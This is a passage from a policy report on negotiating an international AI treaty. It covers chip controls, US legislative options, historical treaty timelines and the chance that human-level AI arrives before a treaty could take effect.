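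Supporters reply that members could deny outsiders the chips they need. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. If the United States and its allies joined and China did not, they could limit how much AI China built. They already try to do this, and according to BigGo Finance, the US government tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China just before the Shenzhen talks.

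The same method would not work against the United States. The Netherlands has signed both the Call and the Paris declaration, but ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California, so a Dutch embargo on American chipmaking could quickly damage ASML. Chip controls also weaken as the excluded country learns to make its own chips.

A state can cut off access to finished models too. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that in June, US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. Such a cutoff could pressure a country whose businesses relied on American AI, but it also gives every such country a reason to develop its own models or use Chinese ones.

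Treaty members could instead close their markets to AI companies that broke the rules. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, which helped persuade them to join, and every UN member eventually did. The EU already makes compliance with the AI Act a condition of access to its market. But losing market access would not deter a secret military project, which has no customers, and people could still download an open-weight model whose developer was shut out of their market.

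International law limits what treaty members can do to states that have not joined. World Trade Organization members must justify trade bans under its exceptions, such as those for health or national security. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, so attacks like those in the MIRI draft would be very hard to defend legally.

The Security Council can place duties on all states without their consent. It did so in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI could oblige governments to prevent dangerous projects by private groups. But it could not restrain the United States or China against their will, because each can veto it.

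### What a new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Congress can regulate American AI companies whatever other countries do. It could require outside testing and incident reports, let a regulator block a release, or limit the pace of development. It can also hold hearings, demand documents and fund inspectors.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

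Trump can veto any AI bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Lawmakers might avoid a veto by attaching AI rules to a spending bill that the president wants to sign, though they would probably have to accept weaker rules.

Congress has much less power over a treaty. Lawmakers can urge Trump to open talks, but only the president can negotiate and ratify a treaty, and the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote before he can ratify it. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a binding agreement with China would almost certainly need his support and that of many Republican senators.

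A domestic law could still make a later treaty easier. If American companies already had to admit inspectors and report their large training runs, they would have fewer changes to make under a treaty. Congress could also write a law whose strictest limits took effect only once China adopted equivalent ones and inspectors could check them. That would give China a reason to negotiate, and American companies would not have to slow down alone.

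## Could a treaty be in force in time?

If a treaty on AI took as long as most earlier treaties, human-level AI could well arrive first. Governments have usually needed more than six years to get from the first formal talks in a new field to a verifiable treaty. They have sometimes finished in about two years, but only when earlier talks or an earlier treaty had settled most of the hard questions.

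### How long past treaties took

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signed | In force | Checking began | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests, except underground) | May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | No inspections | 8 years 5 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | February 1972 | 6 years 6 months |
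| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 17 years 3 months |
| Vienna Convention (ozone layer) | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | No limits to check | 6 years 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-destroying chemicals) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Yearly reports, no inspections | 2 years 1 month |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 6 years 7 months |
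| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 | 2 years |

The median total is 6 years 7 months, counting to each treaty's first inspections, or to its entry into force if it has no inspections. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty began when the first inspection agreement under it took effect.

Both of the two-year treaties had a head start from an earlier treaty. The Montreal Protocol added limits to the Vienna Convention, and those limits took effect seven years after governments began talks on the ozone layer. At that pace, talks on a framework convention on AI that began in January 2027 would lead to binding limits in January 2034. New START replaced START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. START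 did not take effect until 1994, according to DVIDS's *New START Treaty to Take Effect Feb. 5*, a US military news report.

### What made the fast ones fast

The test ban took eight years, but diplomats spent very little of that time writing the treaty. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* attributes the delay to technical problems of verification, different approaches to security and changing Cold War tensions. According to the Arms Control Association, when the nuclear powers began new talks in 1958, the United States insisted on inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted to agree on a treaty first and verification later.

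The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened both governments, and they negotiated the treaty only months afterwards, as Kimball and Boese note in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The negotiators also stopped trying to ban underground tests. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin, because each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside. The negotiators agreed on the text in ten days in July 1963. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* says the earlier years of discussion had greatly reduced the disagreements. The treaty was in force 12 weeks after the July talks began.

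The INF Treaty shows that a crisis can also stop talks. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 as new American missiles arrived in Europe, and the two sides did not negotiate in 1984. After talks resumed in March 1985, it took three years and four months to get inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive inspections in October 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Defense history of the treaty, and the two leaders signed the treaty 14 months later.

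Inspections under the INF Treaty began only a month after it took effect, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The United States had set up that agency in January 1988, before the Senate voted on the treaty. The Senate was slow, and *The Foreign Service Journal* (2012) reports that a Moscow summit at the end of May forced it to finish.

New START was quick because the United States and Russia had already inspected each other's forces under START for 15 years. Even so, inspections stopped when START expired in December 2009, and American inspectors did not return to Russia until 13 April 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). An AI treaty with a five-year expiry date could leave a similar gap. To avoid it, the parties would need to start renewing the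 treaty at least two years before it lapsed, when they would have had at most three years to learn from it.

Having few parties helps a treaty enter into force sooner, but it doesn't guarantee speed. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and then another 180 days, which explains much of the four years between signature and entry into force. But START, which had only two parties when it was signed, took about 12 years from the start of negotiations to entry into force.

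### How well they compare with AI

New START is probably the least useful guide to a first AI treaty, since the United States and China have no earlier agreement to copy and have never inspected each other's data centres. The INF Treaty is a little closer, because AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But an AI treaty would be harder to check, because it would cover millions of chips that their owners kept using, while the two sides destroyed the 2,692 missiles covered by the INF Treaty.

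The test ban is a better model for getting started. Governments could begin with what they can already check, such as the number of chips in very large data centres, and leave research on algorithms for later. But the work may move to where the treaty does not apply. After 1963, the nuclear powers tested underground and continued to develop new weapons.

The Montreal Protocol regulated an industry with few producers, as frontier AI has, but those producers could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. There is no obvious substitute for a frontier model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain might appeal to countries without frontier AI, but the treaty set no numerical limits on the arsenals of countries that already had nuclear weapons. Although it relied on an inspection agency founded in 1957, its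 first inspection agreement took effect almost two years after the treaty did.

The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the closest match for a worldwide treaty with strict limits. Its inspectors visit commercial factories that make legitimate products from chemicals that also have military uses. Companies feared that inspections would expose their secrets. The convention was also the slowest of the seven.

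Recent AI agreements have been much quicker, but they leave out the difficult parts. The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in May 2024 after about two years of talks. Javadi notes in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that the convention exempts national security systems. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). A duty to report incidents might take about as long as these agreements did, but a ban on large training runs would probably take longer.

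### Quicker legal routes

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer when the United States signed and ratified New START. International law has several ways to save time, but most shorten only the stage after governments have agreed on a text.

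States can apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the treaty allows it or the negotiators agree. A state can normally stop by giving notice. After a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people on 21 August 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September and promised to apply it immediately. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, six weeks after the attack, but only because the treaty and the inspectors already existed. They later found that Syria had not declared everything. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü (2026), who ran the inspection agency at the time, argue that the world has governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI.

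A US president can apply a treaty provisionally only as far as existing American law allows. Limits on private AI companies would probably need a new law first, so provisional application would save the United States less time than it saved Syria.

A second route is for the United States and China to make an agreement and open it to others later. The test ban needed ratification only by its three original parties to take effect. Any other state could then join, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) counts 125 parties. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt to superintelligence could likewise work without worldwide membership, as long as the members controlled the chip supply. Starting with two countries would avoid years of waiting for ratifications, but the two governments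 with the most to lose would have to agree first.

The third route is an executive agreement, which avoids the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. The Senate took 11 years to approve a tax treaty with Chile, according to *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law*. A president can make an executive agreement alone or with the approval of majorities in both houses of Congress, and it is as binding as a treaty under international law. According to the blog post *Treaties Don't Exist*, executive agreements made up 94% of the international agreements the United States completed between 1946 and 1999.

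Arms control offers a precedent for moving quickly. In May 1972 President Nixon signed an agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and it took effect that October after both houses of Congress approved it. A 1961 US law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for limits on armaments, but it is unclear whether a court would count frontier AI as an armament.

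Executive agreements are also easier to leave. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and it took effect less than 11 months after its adoption in December 2015. President Trump took the United States out in 2020. If the Chinese government expected the next president to leave an AI agreement too, it would have less reason to open its data centres.

The fastest route is a Security Council resolution. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council required all countries to criminalise the financing of terrorism, in a resolution that took several of its duties from a 1999 convention not yet in force. But on AI, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* describes the Security Council as held back by geopolitical deadlock. Because the US and China both hold vetoes, a resolution could not replace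 an agreement between them, but it could quickly extend one to all other countries.

### The chance that AI comes first

If talks start at time s and the lead time is L, the treaty is ready at s + L. The chance that human-level AI comes first is then the forecast probability that it arrives by that date:

P(AI first) = F(s + L),

where F(t) is the probability of arrival by time t. The table uses the three forecasts from earlier, filling in years between their figures by the same straight-line method. The last column weights them equally, takes 50% for Lifland and colleagues, and rounds down.

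| Talks start | Lead time | Treaty ready by the end of | Lifland and colleagues | Erdil | Ord | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 2 years | 2028 | at least 35–65% | 20% | under 10% | at least 23% |
| January 2027 | 4 years | 2030 | at least 35–65% | 25% | 17% | at least 30% |
| January 2027 | 8 years | 2034 | at least 35–65% | 35% | 34% | at least 39% |
| January 2029 | 2 years | 2030 | at least 35–65% | 25% | 17% | at least 30% |
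| January 2029 | 4 years | 2032 | at least 35–65% | 30% | 26% | at least 35% |
| January 2029 | 8 years | 2036 | at least 35–65% | 40% | 43% | at least 44% |

Serious talks could start in about January 2027 at the earliest. The Stack reports signs that UN leaders will push for a meeting in May 2027 to start considering a treaty, but negotiations would still be some way off at that point.

With a four-year lead time, waiting until 2029 raises the chance that AI arrives before a treaty is in force by 5 percentage points on Erdil's forecast and 9 on Ord's. The figures for Lifland and colleagues are fixed minimums, so the last column understates both that chance and how much waiting adds to it.

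Taking two years off a treaty's lead time has the same effect as starting two years earlier, so governments can make up for a late start by preparing before they agree on any limits, for example by developing inspection equipment and training inspectors. If engineers need six years to make chip-monitoring devices reliable, an AI treaty that depends on those devices has a lead time of at least six years, however quickly diplomats negotiate.

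### Short timelines cut both ways

Starting work on a treaty two years earlier makes a difference only if human-level AI arrives after the earlier treaty would be ready but before the later one would. Suppose the lead time is four years, so a treaty started in 2027 is ready in 2031 and one started in 2029 is ready in 2033. Both would be too late for AI that arrives in 2028 and in time for AI that arrives in 2045. The earlier start would matter only if AI arrived in 2031 or 2032.

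Most first treaties in a field have taken 5 to 13 years. With lead times that long, starting early helps most if human-level AI is 5 to 15 years away. Someone who expects it in about 2035 therefore has more reason to open treaty talks than someone who is sure it will come in 2027, even though the second person is more worried.

The second person urgently needs to know what governments could do within a year. Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* recommends official channels for discussing AI risks, nonbinding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about misuse and accidents. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) adds a way of defining urgent safety concerns and sharing AI research. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link in June 1963,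 eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working by the end of August. Measures like these could help governments manage an accident, but they are weak because they would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

A temporary halt during talks would do more. When test-ban talks began in 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped full-scale nuclear tests for nearly three years. The halt had no inspections and ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A similar halt to the largest AI training runs might be just as fragile, but it would give negotiators more time. If it delayed human-level AI by a year, it would improve the odds of having a treaty in force in time as much as shortening the treaty's lead time by a year.

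The other response is to have a treaty ready for a moment when governments suddenly want one. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could produce real change if decision-makers are well prepared. It recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks that include agreed red lines. It also recommends that governments give their AI safety institutes formal crisis roles in advance. The inspections in Syria and the resolution of 2001 support this advice, since in each case much of the legal text was already written.

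But the plan depends on a crisis that frightens governments into changing their minds and still leaves time for a response. The attacks on Hugging Face and the software maintainer in July 2026 led to meetings and declarations but no binding limits. If the next incident is much worse, it may be too late for a treaty to help.

### Is a small chance enough to start?

Someone who thinks human-level AI is unlikely to arrive soon can still have good reason to start talks, because talking is cheap. Take Ord's forecast, on which starting in 2027 instead of 2029 improves the chance of being in time by about 9 points if the lead time is four years. Suppose there is only a one in four chance that the talks produce a treaty, and that a treaty in time would halve a 10% risk of human extinction. The early start then reduces that risk by

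0.09 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0011,

or about 0.11 percentage points. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is an expected saving of about nine million lives. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% would still get about 90,000. The one in four is a guess, but it would have to be far too high before the cost of sending diplomats to Geneva mattered.

This reasoning fails if talks do harm. A government might use them as an excuse to put off its own laws, or a rival might use them to stall while it caught up. Talks can also last for years without producing a treaty, as they did when NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed cutting their armies in central Europe from 1973 to 1989. But once the politics changed, new talks produced a treaty in 20 months.

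Accepting limits on AI development would mean giving up far more than holding talks would, so a small chance of early human-level AI is a much weaker reason for limits than for talks. Some opponents of limits also distinguish the two. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", argues that AI has no equivalent of the warship tonnage that navies once agreed to limit, and that nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules.

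That is a good reason not to sign a limit nobody can check, but also a reason to start working on the checks. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* points out that nuclear diplomacy began without a complete set of rules. Governments shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war and wrote separate treaties on testing, proliferation and other parts of the problem as they came to understand them. Talks on AI could begin the same way, with the first sessions on which incidents to report, how to count chips and what inspectors would need to see. A government that took part in 2027 could still refuse any limit on development in 2029.
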